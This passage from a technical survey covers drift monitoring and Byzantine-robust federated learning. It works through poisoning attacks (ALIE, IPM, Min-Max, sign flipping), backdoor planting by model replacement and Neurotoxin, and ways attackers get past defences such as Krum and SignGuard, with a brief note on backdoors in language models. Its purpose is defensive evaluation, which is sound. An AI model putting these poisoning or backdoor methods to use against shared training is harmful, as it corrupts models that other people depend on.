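*WATCH* (2025) adapts conformal martingales to mild data drift. It weights earlier cases to account for the change in inputs, so an alarm signals a change that is too large or of the wrong kind for the weighting to correct. A second martingale monitors only the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the likely cause is extreme data drift. If only the weighted martingale does, concept drift is more likely, although the input monitor may have missed a change.

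Other methods need no new labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one by Amoukou and colleagues (2024), who train a second model to estimate the first model's errors. Zhang and colleagues object that the false-alarm guarantees of such methods rest on hard-to-check assumptions about the deployed model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Concept drift can break this match even when the inputs stay the same.

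The method of Leest and colleagues reproduces an observed change on earlier data whose correct answers are known, then measures the model's performance on the altered data. This requires determining whether the population changed or the data pipeline broke. A shift toward older customers and a fault that adds ten years to every recorded age can produce the same age distribution, but only the fault requires repairing the pipeline. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of the model's current performance.

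*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes a monitor for a type of pretrained model that makes predictions from tables. The monitor combines a test for changed inputs with an estimate of harm, and raises an alarm only when both signals are high. The paper acknowledges that harm can occur without a visible change in the inputs but assumes this is rare, which unlabelled inputs could not confirm. It also states that no absolute limit on false alarms is possible once the distribution has shifted, because the old cases no longer show what normal variation looks like. It guarantees only that harmless shifts cause no more false alarms than they would with the input test alone, because the harm estimate can cancel that test's alarms but never add any.

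## Simulated attacks on robust aggregation

The proofs bound the damage that the worst possible updates can do, but they don't show how easily an attacker can find such updates. Researchers study this by simulating the server, the honest clients and the attackers in one program.

### The usual experiment

Most simulations train a small image classifier on a public dataset, commonly MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Each has ten classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Researchers divide the training images among about 10 to 200 clients, make 10% to 40% of the clients attackers, train for hundreds or thousands of rounds, and measure accuracy on images that no client trained on.

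To make the clients' data differ, the program often splits each class among the clients in proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution's parameter α controls how uneven the split is. With a large α, every client gets a similar mix of classes, while with α = 0.1, most images of a class go to a few clients.

Simulated attackers, like those assumed in the proofs, often read all honest updates before choosing their own. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object that such an attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss the round's deadline.

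Simulations also usually include every client in every round. *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of attacks and defences, does so because drawing clients at random could give the attackers a majority in some rounds.

### How the main attacks work

Sign flipping is the simplest deliberate attack. The attackers compute an honest gradient g and send −λg to increase the model's loss. If two of seven workers do this with λ = 1, the plain average shrinks to 3/7 of its honest value but keeps its direction. Reversing the direction requires λ above 2.5. The median and trimmed mean discard such values when honest updates agree, as in the example with two workers that send −10.

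"A Little Is Enough" (ALIE), which Baruch and colleagues published in 2019, keeps the false values within the honest spread. For each coordinate, the attackers calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values, and all of them send μ − zσ. They choose z so that just enough honest values lie even lower to form a majority together with their own. If the honest values follow a normal distribution with cumulative distribution function Φ, this gives

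$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n-f}.$$

With 50 clients and 20 attackers, the right-hand side is 24/30 = 0.8, so z is about 0.84. About six of the 30 honest values lie below μ − 0.84σ. These and the 20 false values make up 26 of the 50, so the median equals the attackers' value. With ten attackers, z is 0.25.

Krum also fails to reject these updates. The expected squared distance per coordinate is 2σ² between two honest updates, but only (1 + z²)σ² between a false update and an honest one, or 1.71σ² with 20 attackers. The false updates are therefore closer to the honest ones than the honest ones are to each other. The false updates are also identical, which improves their Krum scores further.

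Each false value is modest, but they all push in the same direction every round. Late in training, when the average gradient is small compared with σ, subtracting even 0.25σ can reverse its sign. Worker momentum helps because it reduces σ. In a test by Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10, momentum kept by the clients consistently improved accuracy under ALIE. Momentum kept by the server hardly helped when 10% of clients were attackers and lowered accuracy in other cases.

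Inner-product manipulation (IPM) exploits the fact that most robust rules guarantee an output within some distance of the honest average, but not one that points in a similar direction. The attackers send the honest average multiplied by −ε. Suppose that near the end of training five honest workers send −0.8, −0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Their average is 0.1, so two attackers with ε = 1 send −0.1 each. The median of the seven values is −0.1 and the trimmed mean is about −0.03, so both move the model the wrong way. The median's error of 0.2 is small next to the honest standard deviation of 0.61, and no guarantee is violated. The plain average is 0.04, which is too small but has the right sign.

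Optimised attacks search for the most harmful update that will still pass. In Min-Max, the attackers start from the honest average μ, choose a harmful direction p of length 1, and send μ + γp with the largest γ that satisfies

$$\max_i \|\mu + \gamma p - g_i\| \le \max_{i,j}\|g_i - g_j\|,$$

where the $g_i$ are the honest updates. No false update is then further from an honest one than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. For honest values between 0.8 and 1.2, the lowest permitted value is 0.8, which explains why that number was so awkward for the robust rules earlier.

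High dimension gives attackers much more room, as in the single-coordinate attack on Krum. In that example, Min-Max would let an attacker move about 10 in one direction. Honest deviations mostly cancel because they point in many directions, whereas the attackers all choose the same one.

This shared direction can also make the malicious updates detectable. The Divide-and-Conquer (DnC) defence finds the direction along which the updates vary most and removes the updates furthest along it. In the Blades tests on CIFAR-10, it withstood Min-Max but remained vulnerable to ALIE. Li and colleagues point out that Min-Max updates typically deviate more, which makes them more harmful if they get past the defence but easier to detect.

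Other attacks adapt to one aggregation rule. The Fang attack, for example, adjusts a harmful update until Krum selects it. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for such tests, automates the same idea for ALIE and IPM. It tries a range of values for z in ALIE or ε in IPM and sends the update that moves the rule's output furthest from the honest average.

### Backdoors

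The attacks above lower overall accuracy, so an operator with a good test set can notice them. A backdoor changes the model's answer only for inputs with a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a driving model might recognise every ordinary stop sign but read one with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. If no test image has the sticker, test accuracy stays the same even if the attack works every time. Researchers therefore also measure the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that the model misclassifies as the attacker wants.

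Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark, describe several ways to plant a backdoor. The simplest is to add the trigger to some of a client's training images and change their labels. In model replacement, an attacker trains a complete model X that contains the backdoor and makes the server adopt it. If the current model is w and the server's step size is η, the attacker sends

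$$\frac{n}{\eta}(X - w).$$

As in the earlier attack on the plain average, the factor n cancels the server's division, and the model moves almost to X. With 100 clients and η = 1, the false update is 100 times as long as the change it produces in the model. A limit on the length of updates prevents this, so attackers who expect a limit spread the change over many rounds or clients.

Some backdoors are designed to be hard to filter out or erase. In a distributed backdoor, each attacker trains on only part of the trigger, and the full trigger appears only in inputs to the finished model. Neurotoxin changes mainly parameters that honest clients rarely update, so later training doesn't erase the backdoor. Edge-case backdoors use rare but genuine-looking inputs, such as digits from old handwritten documents. Honest clients can have such inputs too, so a filter strict enough to remove these updates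 may also remove honest ones.

### How the rankings change between benchmarks

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks used in its first tests. Benchmarks run many attacks against many defences under the same conditions.

Li and colleagues used the Blades software to test six aggregation rules against six attacks in about 1,500 trials. The data came from the image datasets Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and from sensor readings of 30 people who carried a phone while walking, sitting or lying down. The image tests had 60 clients, up to 40% of them attackers. The rules were the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and three newer methods that combine several techniques. The newer methods generally did better, but the results depended strongly on how the clients trained.

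When clients sent one gradient per round, sign flipping had little effect on any of the six aggregation rules on Fashion-MNIST, even with 30% attackers. When clients took 20 local steps between rounds, 15% attackers were enough to disrupt four of the six. The ALIE and Min-Max attacks, by contrast, had large effects on single gradients and weaker effects after 20 steps. Sign flipping probably became more disruptive because the attackers climb the loss for 20 steps, and the gradient tends to get steeper as they do.

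DnC's designers reported that it withstood several attacks when up to 20% of clients were malicious, but they had tested it only with single gradients. With 20 local steps on Fashion-MNIST, it failed when 5% of clients flipped the signs of their updates.

SignGuard, another of the newer rules, groups updates by their shares of positive and negative entries and keeps the largest group. It stopped the standard forms of ALIE and Min-Max. Li and colleagues then wrote a version that reversed half the signs before calculating the false update but kept the overall share of positive ones. This version got past SignGuard because the defence had detected a side effect of the attack that the attacker could easily remove.

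On CIFAR-10, ALIE did considerably more damage when the clients' data differed more (α = 0.1) than when the data were more evenly divided, as the wider spread of honest updates would suggest. Noise that clients add for privacy has a similar effect. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) reports that, at a strict privacy setting with 10% of clients attacking, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell almost to random guessing under all six rules. Attacks adapted to both the privacy noise and the aggregation rule did more damage than standard ones.

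Some of the damage arises outside the aggregation rule. Random noise from 10% of the clients defeated four rules on Fashion-MNIST, partly because it pushed the model to a point where the honest clients' gradients became very large. Ordinary gradient clipping and batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network at a steady scale, reduced the problem.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, FLPoison, is broader, combining 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training algorithms and two levels of heterogeneity for a total of 2,040 settings. On MNIST, the attacks that reduced the model's accuracy most were ALIE, IPM and a relative of Min-Max. On CIFAR-10, they were random noise, sign flipping and the Fang attack. Simple attacks, which looked easy to stop in the earlier examples, were therefore among the most damaging on the harder dataset. Testing a defence only against the most recent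 attacks could miss its weakness to simple ones.

In ByzFL, González and colleagues handle such reversals by recording the model's highest accuracy during training under each attack and reporting the lowest of these figures. Suppose one rule reaches 90% under ALIE and 40% under IPM, while another reaches 70% and 65%. Their averages are close, at 65% and 67.5%, but the second rule's worst result is 25 points higher. In an example with ten honest clients holding very different data and two attackers, clipping and nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean did well under tuned ALIE but much worse under two other attacks.

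This score is still optimistic in two ways. It covers only the attacks the user listed, whereas κ covers every possible update. It also uses the highest accuracy reached during the run, so a later collapse in accuracy doesn't lower it.

### Trusted data and learned weights

The defences described so far compare updates only with one another. A server with a small clean dataset of its own can instead check updates against a trusted reference, so it no longer needs an honest majority.

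FLTrust, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, works in four steps:

1. The server trains on its own data to obtain a trusted update $g_0$.
2. It gives each client's update $g_i$ a score $S_i$, the cosine of the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative.
3. It rescales every update to the length of $g_0$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates with the scores as weights.

Suppose the trusted update is (1, 0), and two honest clients send (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). Their scores are 0.8 and 0.6. An attacker who sends (−100, 0) scores zero. The result is

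$$\frac{0.8\,(0.8,\ 0.6) + 0.6\,(0.6,\ -0.8)}{1.4} \approx (0.71,\ 0).$$

An attacker's update has no influence unless it points at least partly in the trusted direction. At an angle θ from that direction, the update's weight is cos θ and the sideways part of the rescaled update is sin θ. The sideways pull is therefore proportional to cos θ sin θ, which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at 45 degrees. Many attackers can still combine their pulls by choosing the same side.

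The extra assumption is that the trusted data represent all honest clients. If the server's scans all come from old machines, the hospital with the new scanner may send an update at more than 90 degrees to the trusted one. The server then gives that update no weight, as if the hospital were faulty, although the gap is in the server's own data.

In trial-function methods such as BANT, presented in 2026, the server measures how a client's update changes the loss on a trial dataset. It gives the client more trust if the update lowers the loss and less if the update raises it. This catches a harmful update of any length or direction, as long as the harm shows in the trial data. A backdoor with an unknown trigger would not show there. The server also has to run the model on the trial data for each client it checks, whereas FLTrust needs only one training run on the server.

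*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) presents FedLAW, a method that needs no trusted data. FedLAW learns each client's weight $w_i$ along with the model. The weights must add up to 1, none may exceed a limit t, and at most s may be nonzero. If the server sets s = n − f and t = 1/(n − f), it must drop f clients and weight the rest equally. A larger t lets the remaining clients' weights differ.

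Each step of training takes two exchanges. The clients first send gradients, which the server combines using the clients' current weights to compute a trial model. The clients then report their loss and gradient at the trial model. The server raises the weights of clients whose gradients agree with the new overall gradient, lowers those of clients with a high loss, applies the limits, and then updates the model.

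In tests with 200 clients, FedLAW did best when there were many attackers. On CIFAR-10, when data differed moderately between clients and 40% of them sent gradients based on wrong labels, it reached 70.5% accuracy. Bulyan, the next best method, reached 62.2%, although its guarantee doesn't cover so many attackers. When the data differed greatly and 40% of clients reversed their gradients, FedLAW reached 59.4% and the next best method 56.2%. Under the ALIE attack, FedLAW only matched the strongest alternatives.

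FedLAW requires the server to choose s, so the server still needs an estimate of the number of attackers. The main resilience theorem also requires a limit on the length of false updates, which the server can enforce by clipping. Clients report their own losses, so an attacker can report a loss of zero. Parsa and colleagues prove a separate result for false losses, but the weight formula penalizes an honest hospital whose true loss is high because its cases are unusually difficult.

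### Are there that many attackers?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that most of these experiments have little to do with federated systems in use. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had earlier designed the Min-Max attack. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. Buying and modifying each phone would cost about $25, and anyone with access to so many devices could make more money by stealing passwords than by attacking the model.

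The paper distinguishes attackers who can only feed bad data to an app from those who break into the device and write the update themselves. It compares earlier studies with what it considers realistic for systems that train on phones:

| | Earlier studies | Realistic range for phones |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 50–100 | thousands to billions |
| Clients per round | all | a small fraction |
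| Attackers who supply bad data | 20–50% | at most 0.1% |
| Attackers who write updates | 20–50% | at most 0.01% |

The tests used 1,000 to 34,000 clients, and the server sampled 25 to 50 of them per round. With up to 1% attackers, most attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under the trimmed mean, MultiKrum and norm-bounding. Norm-bounding needs the least computation of the three. The server shortens every update longer than a fixed limit and takes the plain average, which is the same as centered clipping around zero. In a round with 5,000 clients, MultiKrum would have to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates.

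Some robust rules reduced accuracy even without attackers. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clients whose data differed, the plain average, the trimmed mean and norm-bounding all reached 86.6% accuracy, while Bulyan reached 81.1% and Krum only 46.9%. An operator who expects very few attackers would lose far more accuracy by using Krum than by ignoring the attackers.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also claim that the plain average is highly robust in practice, but their evidence for this is weaker. When 0.01% of clients are attackers who write their own updates, they report an accuracy loss of ten points on a dataset of handwritten characters in their introduction, but about two in their results section. They also compare the highest accuracy reached at any time during training, which can come from before the model was ruined. An attacker can multiply a false update by 10²⁰, and they note that a single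 selected attacker then prevents any further learning. With 50 clients per round, an attacker is selected once every 200 rounds on average, and the chance of selecting none in 1,000 rounds is below 1%. An operator could go back to an earlier version of the model, but the next selected attacker would ruin that one too. Norm-bounding removes this particular danger with almost no drawback.

Norm-bounding was slightly less effective than the rules that need more computation. In a 5,000-round run with 0.1% attackers who wrote their own updates, it lost up to five points, while MultiKrum and the trimmed mean lost none.

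Proponents of worst-case guarantees argue that they remove the need to predict what attackers will do. Such predictions have often been wrong, as the history of DnC and SignGuard shows. But a guarantee still requires a limit on f, the number of attackers, and setting that limit is also a prediction. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the limit and about how much accuracy and computation an operator should give up in case the prediction is wrong.

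Percentages such as 0.01% don't apply to small groups of organisations, where one compromised hospital out of ten is already 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that bad data from users had no effect in such groups, even with the plain average. They didn't test attackers who write updates there, because they consider it unlikely that anyone could break into a bank or hospital for long enough, given contracts and professionally maintained software. Their argument is a judgement about security rather than a measurement, and it doesn't cover hardware faults such as a faulty memory chip.

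Later work supports parts of both positions. Chen and colleagues ran attacks with image, text and tabular data under more realistic conditions, including slow devices and unreliable connections. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong became unstable or lost their effect, and some backdoors became easier to notice because they also lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs. Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed listed a robust rule such as Krum or Bulyan as a feature.

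Two of their calculations need care. They say that if the server draws 10 of 100 clients, an attacker must control 71 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. (If the server can't draw the same client twice in a round, 69 are enough.) But an attacker doesn't need four in every round, and one who controls 20 clients gets at least four in about one round in nine. They also put the chance of an attack in five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, which is correct for one particular client. If the attacker controls ten clients, the chance that each of the five rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%.

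*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) tested a coordinated attack against a defence called MUD-HoG. When 10% of clients were attackers, accuracy fell from 91% to 67% on MNIST and from 70% to 10%, the level of random guessing, on CIFAR-10. Every defence tested failed when attackers exceeded 30%. The attack was sometimes slightly weaker when clients' data differed greatly, contrary to the usual pattern. These results show that new attacks still defeat published defences, but they don't refute Shejwalkar and colleagues, because 10% is a thousand times the share they consider realistic for such attackers on phones.

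When a server selects clients at random, attackers may be the majority in some rounds. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, proves that a server can combine robustness with partial participation by clipping the differences between successive gradients. An honest gradient can change only a little when the model has moved only a little, so the server can set a tight limit on these differences. This limits the harm attackers can do even in the rounds where they are the majority.

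### From image classifiers to language models

Blades, FLPoison and the tests of FedLAW all use networks far smaller than a large language model. A defence's failure in these tests is better evidence of how it would perform on a large model than its success is. ALIE places the median at μ − 0.84σ regardless of what the values represent, and a defence that fails on pictures of clothes is not robust in general. But a defence that keeps 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 may not protect a model that writes text.

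The size of the updates affects which defences are practical. An update for a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. A server that has to hold 100 of them separately needs 14 TB of memory each round, whereas a server that averages them only has to keep a running total. This problem doesn't show up in experiments on MNIST, where an update fits easily into memory.

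The results on heterogeneity apply to language models only when workers train on different data. If hospitals or law firms jointly adapt a model to their own documents, for example, their updates differ as they do in the image tests with a small α. Workers in one data centre can draw from the same shuffled text, so mini-batch noise is the main variation that can hide an attacker's updates.

Damage is also harder to measure in language models. A ten-class image classifier's accuracy covers all its possible answers, but a language model can answer normally on every standard test and still respond to a rare phrase as an attacker intended. Average scores are therefore even less useful for detecting backdoors in language models than in image classifiers.

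## Simulated drift among many clients

In most simulated attacks, honest clients hold different data, but each client's data stay the same throughout training. Other experiments simulate only honest clients, whose data change. Röder and Schleif define three patterns of drift. In gradual drift, the distribution can change only by a limited amount per time step. In sudden drift, one distribution replaces another at a single moment, and in recurring drift, the same distributions repeat with a fixed period.

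### Why one model is not enough

*Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an app that predicts the next word. A news event makes "war" a common word after "Ukraine", but some users hear the news later than others. Suppose ten phones share one model and four have switched to the new word. A model that gives one answer per input can be right for at most six phones. Once five have switched, it is wrong for five whichever word it predicts, and more training doesn't help. Two models, one for each group, could serve all ten.

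Changes in different directions can also cancel out. Suppose a model estimates house prices from floor area alone, and prices rise by 20% in one city and fall by 20% in another. The two cities' updates have opposite directions, so they average to nearly zero and the model stays wrong in both cities.

If only the input distribution P(x) changes, a sufficiently flexible model can still serve every client, because each input keeps its correct answer. Jothimurugesan and colleagues count any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers as concept drift, not only changes in P(y|x).

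Averages also hide local changes from a central monitor. If ten equally weighted clients each have a 10% error rate and one client's rate rises to 40%, the pooled rate rises only to 13%. Jothimurugesan and colleagues found a real case in satellite images taken across five world regions over 16 years, where a model had to classify the images by building type or land use. In Africa, the share of single-unit homes rose and the share of places of worship fell, while the worldwide mix changed slowly. After a large change in 2014, a model trained on all regions reached 48% accuracy on African images and 66% on the others.

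### Grouping clients by loss

FedDrift, the algorithm of Jothimurugesan and colleagues, trains several models at once and lets each client check for drift on its own data. At each time step:

1. Each client measures the loss of every current model on its newest data.
2. It joins the group whose model has the lowest loss. If even this loss exceeds the lowest one from the previous time step by more than a threshold δ, the client starts a model of its own.
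3. The server compares every pair of models. With $L_{ij}$ as the loss of model i on data from group j, the distance between them is
$$D(i,j) = \max(L_{ij} - L_{ii},\ L_{ji} - L_{jj},\ 0).$$
4. The server merges the closest pair by averaging the two models, and repeats this until no distance is below δ.
5. The clients train each model with Federated Averaging on the data assigned to it.

Suppose δ = 0.1, and two hospitals that bought the same scanner each start a model. Model 1 has a loss of 0.20 on its own hospital's scans and 0.26 on the other's. Model 2 has a loss of 0.22 on its own hospital's scans and 0.25 on the other's. The distance between the models is 0.06, which is below δ, so the server merges them. New models often do badly on each other's data simply because they have had little training, so the server repeats the comparison at every time step.

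A simpler version, FedDrift-Eager, starts one new model for all clients that detect drift at the same time. It needs less communication but groups together clients that have changed in different ways.

The main experiments used ten clients and ten time steps. Jothimurugesan and colleagues generated drift by moving clients between two or four predefined concepts at staggered times, and some clients later returned to an earlier concept. They compared FedDrift with eight other methods, including plain Federated Averaging, a method that discards everything older than one time step, and two earlier clustering methods. On handwritten digits with four concepts, FedDrift reached 93.8% accuracy, FedDrift-Eager reached 90.7%, and the best of the eight comparison methods reached 83.0%. An idealised version that was given every client's concept reached 94.3%.

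On one artificial dataset with two concepts, however, FedDrift was less accurate than an earlier clustering method (87.3% versus 88.0%). The averages for simulated drift exclude the time steps when drift occurred, so they measure how well a method recovers but not how far accuracy first falls.

The satellite image test used real drift, with each region as a client and each year as a time step. FedDrift reached 64.8%, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative. In 2014 it moved Africa to a model it had already created for Oceania, and two years later it gave Africa its own model. The test is small, with only five clients, but its drift was not chosen to suit the algorithm.

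FedDrift has to send every model to every client, and the server must make more comparisons as models are added. Sharing a model trained by a single client with all the others may also reveal something about that client's data.

### Grouping clients by a description of their data

FEROMA, the profile-mapping method of Li and colleagues, avoids testing every model on every client. Each client sends a profile, a short list of statistics about its data with some random noise added for privacy. The server compares the new profile of client k with the profiles from the previous round. If $D_{kj}$ is the distance to client j's old profile, client j's model receives the weight

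$$w_{kj} = \frac{e^{-D_{kj}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{-D_{kj'}}} .$$

The server can drop weights below a threshold and rescale the rest. The client then starts the next round from the weighted average of the old models.

Suppose a hospital has installed a new scanner, and the distances from its new profile to three old ones are 0, 1 and 3. The weights are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. With a threshold of 0.1, the server drops the third model and rescales the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. The hospital therefore starts from models that suit its new images, even if other hospitals trained them.

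The server matches only against the previous round, so it can lose a model for a condition that no client currently has. After training, it uses unlabelled inputs to assign models to new clients. This assignment misses cases where the same input has a different correct answer, as the earlier result on unlabelled monitoring implies. Li and colleagues report that a small labelled set substantially improves it.

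The FEROMA experiments generated drift with a software toolkit that can isolate classes and swap labels. The clients' data changed every one, two or four rounds, with four types of change at three levels of severity. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of FEROMA and three of the ten methods it was compared with.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CheXpert | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
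| Federated Averaging | 71.8 | 33.0 | 59.1 | 41.0 |
| CFL, an earlier clustering method | 76.6 | 33.9 | 62.3 | 34.8 |
| FedDrift | 57.0 | 29.2 | 72.3 | 42.1 |
| FEROMA | 90.7 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 42.4 |

FEROMA's large gains come from MNIST and CIFAR-10, where Li and colleagues created the drift artificially. They did not alter the characteristics of CheXpert (chest X-rays) or Office-Home (everyday objects), and on these two datasets FEROMA's lead over FedDrift is smaller than the variation between runs.

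FedDrift did worse than Federated Averaging on MNIST here, although it had won by 11 points in its designers' four-concept test on the same digits. The drift was probably too fast for FedDrift, which needs time to train a new model, because the data changed again after four rounds at most. Federated Averaging did slightly better on MNIST when the data changed more often, perhaps because its single model then saw a wider mix of data. FedDrift also needed too much computation to run with 50 or 100 clients, while FEROMA took about as long as Federated Averaging.

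### Replaying stored examples

A client that trains only on its newest data tends to lose what it learned earlier, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Replay counters this by mixing stored examples into the new training data.

Domini, Aguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *C2FL*, use replay for devices that move, such as cars or drones. Nearby devices form a group, elect a leader and average their models without a central server. A device that enters a new area adds the examples from the last one to its memory and trains on old and new examples together. It then blends its model with the group's, giving the group's model a weight of

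$$\alpha = \min\left(0.3,\ \frac{s}{30}\right),$$

where s is the number of rounds since it arrived. The weight is about 3% in the first round and reaches its maximum of 30% in the ninth, so the group's model doesn't immediately overwrite what the device already knows.

The test simulated 50 devices in four areas, each with its own distribution of images from EMNIST, an extended version of MNIST. A fifth of the devices moved to the next area after rounds 30, 60 and 90 of 120. Without replay, a moving device did well only on images from its current area. Replay alone prevented much of the forgetting, and replay combined with averaging did best. Domini and colleagues show these results as curves.

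The score adds up accuracy over all four areas, so a device scores higher if it stays accurate on areas it has left. The comparison covered an earlier system by some of the same researchers and partial versions of the new one, but no rival method for handling drift. Memory was unlimited, which would not be possible on a small device, and all the drift was sudden and artificial.

### Letting an alarm start a training round

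Retraining takes computation and can cause forgetting, so some systems retrain only when there is evidence of drift. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay*, Hallak and Kem (2026) tested this approach on hourly measurements from 12 air-quality stations in Beijing between 2013 and 2017. The clients trained a model on the first year and then received the remaining three years in order. The changes in the data were real, but no one had labelled when they occurred.

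Each station calculates a threshold from its forecast errors in the first year,

$$\text{median error} + 1.4826 \times \text{median distance from that median}.$$

For normally distributed errors, this threshold is about one standard deviation above the median. A station raises an alarm after the errors of two forecasts in a row exceed it. Any alarm starts a training session for all 12 stations. Hallak and Kem include the stations without alarms because the shared model might otherwise move too far towards one station's local change. But the average then favours the majority, so a station that changes alone may benefit little.

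During retraining, each station replays examples from two stores. One permanently holds a tenth of the first year's data, chosen to be representative, and supplies about 80% of the replayed examples. The other holds the 300 most recent examples. Ordinary replay uses one store, in which new examples gradually replace old ones.

The stations forecast temperature, fine dust and wind speed 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead. The score is the forecast error over the three years plus any increase in error on the first year's data, so lower is better.

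| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.1880 |
| Retraining on recent data only | 0.1886 |
| Ordinary replay | 0.1760 |
| Two-tier replay | 0.1559 |

Two-tier replay had the best score in all nine combinations of target and forecast length. Retraining on recent data only was no better on average than leaving the model alone, and for wind speed it was worse. Two other methods without replay, which discourage changes to parameters that were important in the original model, did slightly better than no retraining, with average scores of 0.1799 and 0.1829.

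The experiment is better evidence for the two stores than for the alarm, because every method that retrained used the same alarm. The alarm's threshold is also low. If errors were normal and independent, a station without drift would exceed it 16% of the time, and twice in a row 2.5% of the time. With 12 independent stations, at least one would exceed it twice in a row about 26% of the time. Stations in the same city tend to make errors together, which lowers this figure, but successive forecasts cover overlapping hours, which raises it. Hallak and Kem do not report the number of alarms, so the system may have retrained often without any lasting change.

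### When robust aggregation discards the first sign of change

None of these methods protects the average against false updates. A robust aggregation rule can help, but it can also suppress updates from the first clients to encounter a new condition.

Suppose ten honest clients send values for one parameter. Eight of them send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The other two have just encountered a new condition and send −3. The average of all ten is 0.2. A server that allows for two Byzantine clients uses a trimmed mean with f = 2, so it drops both −3s along with 1.2 and 1.3. The remaining six values average 0.92. The output would be the same if the two clients had sent −30, so it doesn't reflect the size of the change.

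If the two clients are Byzantine instead, the correct output is 1.0, so the trimmed mean is off by 0.08 and the plain average by 0.8. If they are honest, the plain average is correct and the trimmed mean is off by 0.72. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases.

The error can persist throughout training. In this simulation, each client's loss is ½(w − c)², with c = 0 under the old condition and c = 4 under the new one. The table shows the value to which the shared model w converges as more clients move to the new condition. The plain average gives the joint optimum of all ten honest clients.

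| Clients that have changed | Plain average | Trimmed mean (f = 2) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 3.33 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With two changed clients, the trimmed mean leaves the model at 0 however long training lasts. The trimmed mean starts to move when the third client changes, and the median when the fifth does. Once more than half the clients have changed, the bias is toward the new condition, and from eight changed clients on, the trimmed mean excludes those that still work under the old one.

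Worker momentum can make this worse, because it makes lasting differences between clients clearer and retains gradients from before the change.

Jothimurugesan and colleagues describe earlier methods for federated drift that treat the minority of clients with unusual data as a disturbance and reduce their influence so that the main model converges faster. That model then does not learn the drifting clients' new condition.

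Separate models would help the two early clients, but small groups are easier to attack. If one Byzantine client among ten joins two honest clients in a new group, it makes up a third of the group, which a median can still tolerate. If it joins only one honest client, no rule can identify which of the two is honest.

In FEROMA, the server sets the averaging weights from the clients' profiles alone, so a Byzantine client could send an ordinary profile with a false model and still have that model included in other clients' averages.

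### Experiments with both drift and attacks

Very little published work tests honest drift and Byzantine clients together. The main experiments on FedDrift, FEROMA, C2FL and two-tier replay included no attackers. Research on each part of the problem doesn't show how often a defence would mistake a drifting client for an attacker.

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) deals with attackers who disguise false data as drift in a data stream. When the real data is stable, false data can trigger a drift alarm. During a real change, it can slow adaptation considerably, even if false examples are far fewer than real ones. A detector such as DDM is vulnerable to the first attack because it stores new examples after a warning, and the developer trains the next model on them. An attacker who triggers the warning can therefore supply some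 of the new training data.

The Beijing system would give a Byzantine station similar power, since any station can start a training session for all 12. The server could wait for f + 1 alarms, so that at least one comes from an honest client. With f = 2, it would wait for three stations and so respond more slowly to the first honest stations that change.

Training can't be guaranteed to converge if a different group of clients can be Byzantine in every round. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) proves, however, that the DynaBRO method keeps nearly the same long-run convergence rate as with fixed attackers if the group changes in at most about √T of T rounds. For 10,000 rounds, that is around 100 changes, ignoring constant factors.

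DynaBRO reduces the bias that attackers can hide in mini-batch noise. Large batches in every round would do this too, but they would require about T² gradient calculations per worker in total. Instead, the server draws a random number J, which equals 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. The workers compute gradients on batches of size 1, $2^{J-1}$ and $2^J$. The server applies a robust rule to each batch size separately and combines the three results as

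$$g = g^0 + 2^J\left(g^J - g^{J-1}\right),$$

where $g^j$ is the result for batches of size $2^j$. It omits the second term if $2^J$ exceeds T. The factor $2^J$ exactly offsets the probability of drawing J, so in expectation the intermediate terms cancel and leave the result for the largest permitted batch. The server thus gets the low bias of very large batches for an average cost of about log T gradients per round. An extra filter guards against attackers who change while a large batch is being processed.

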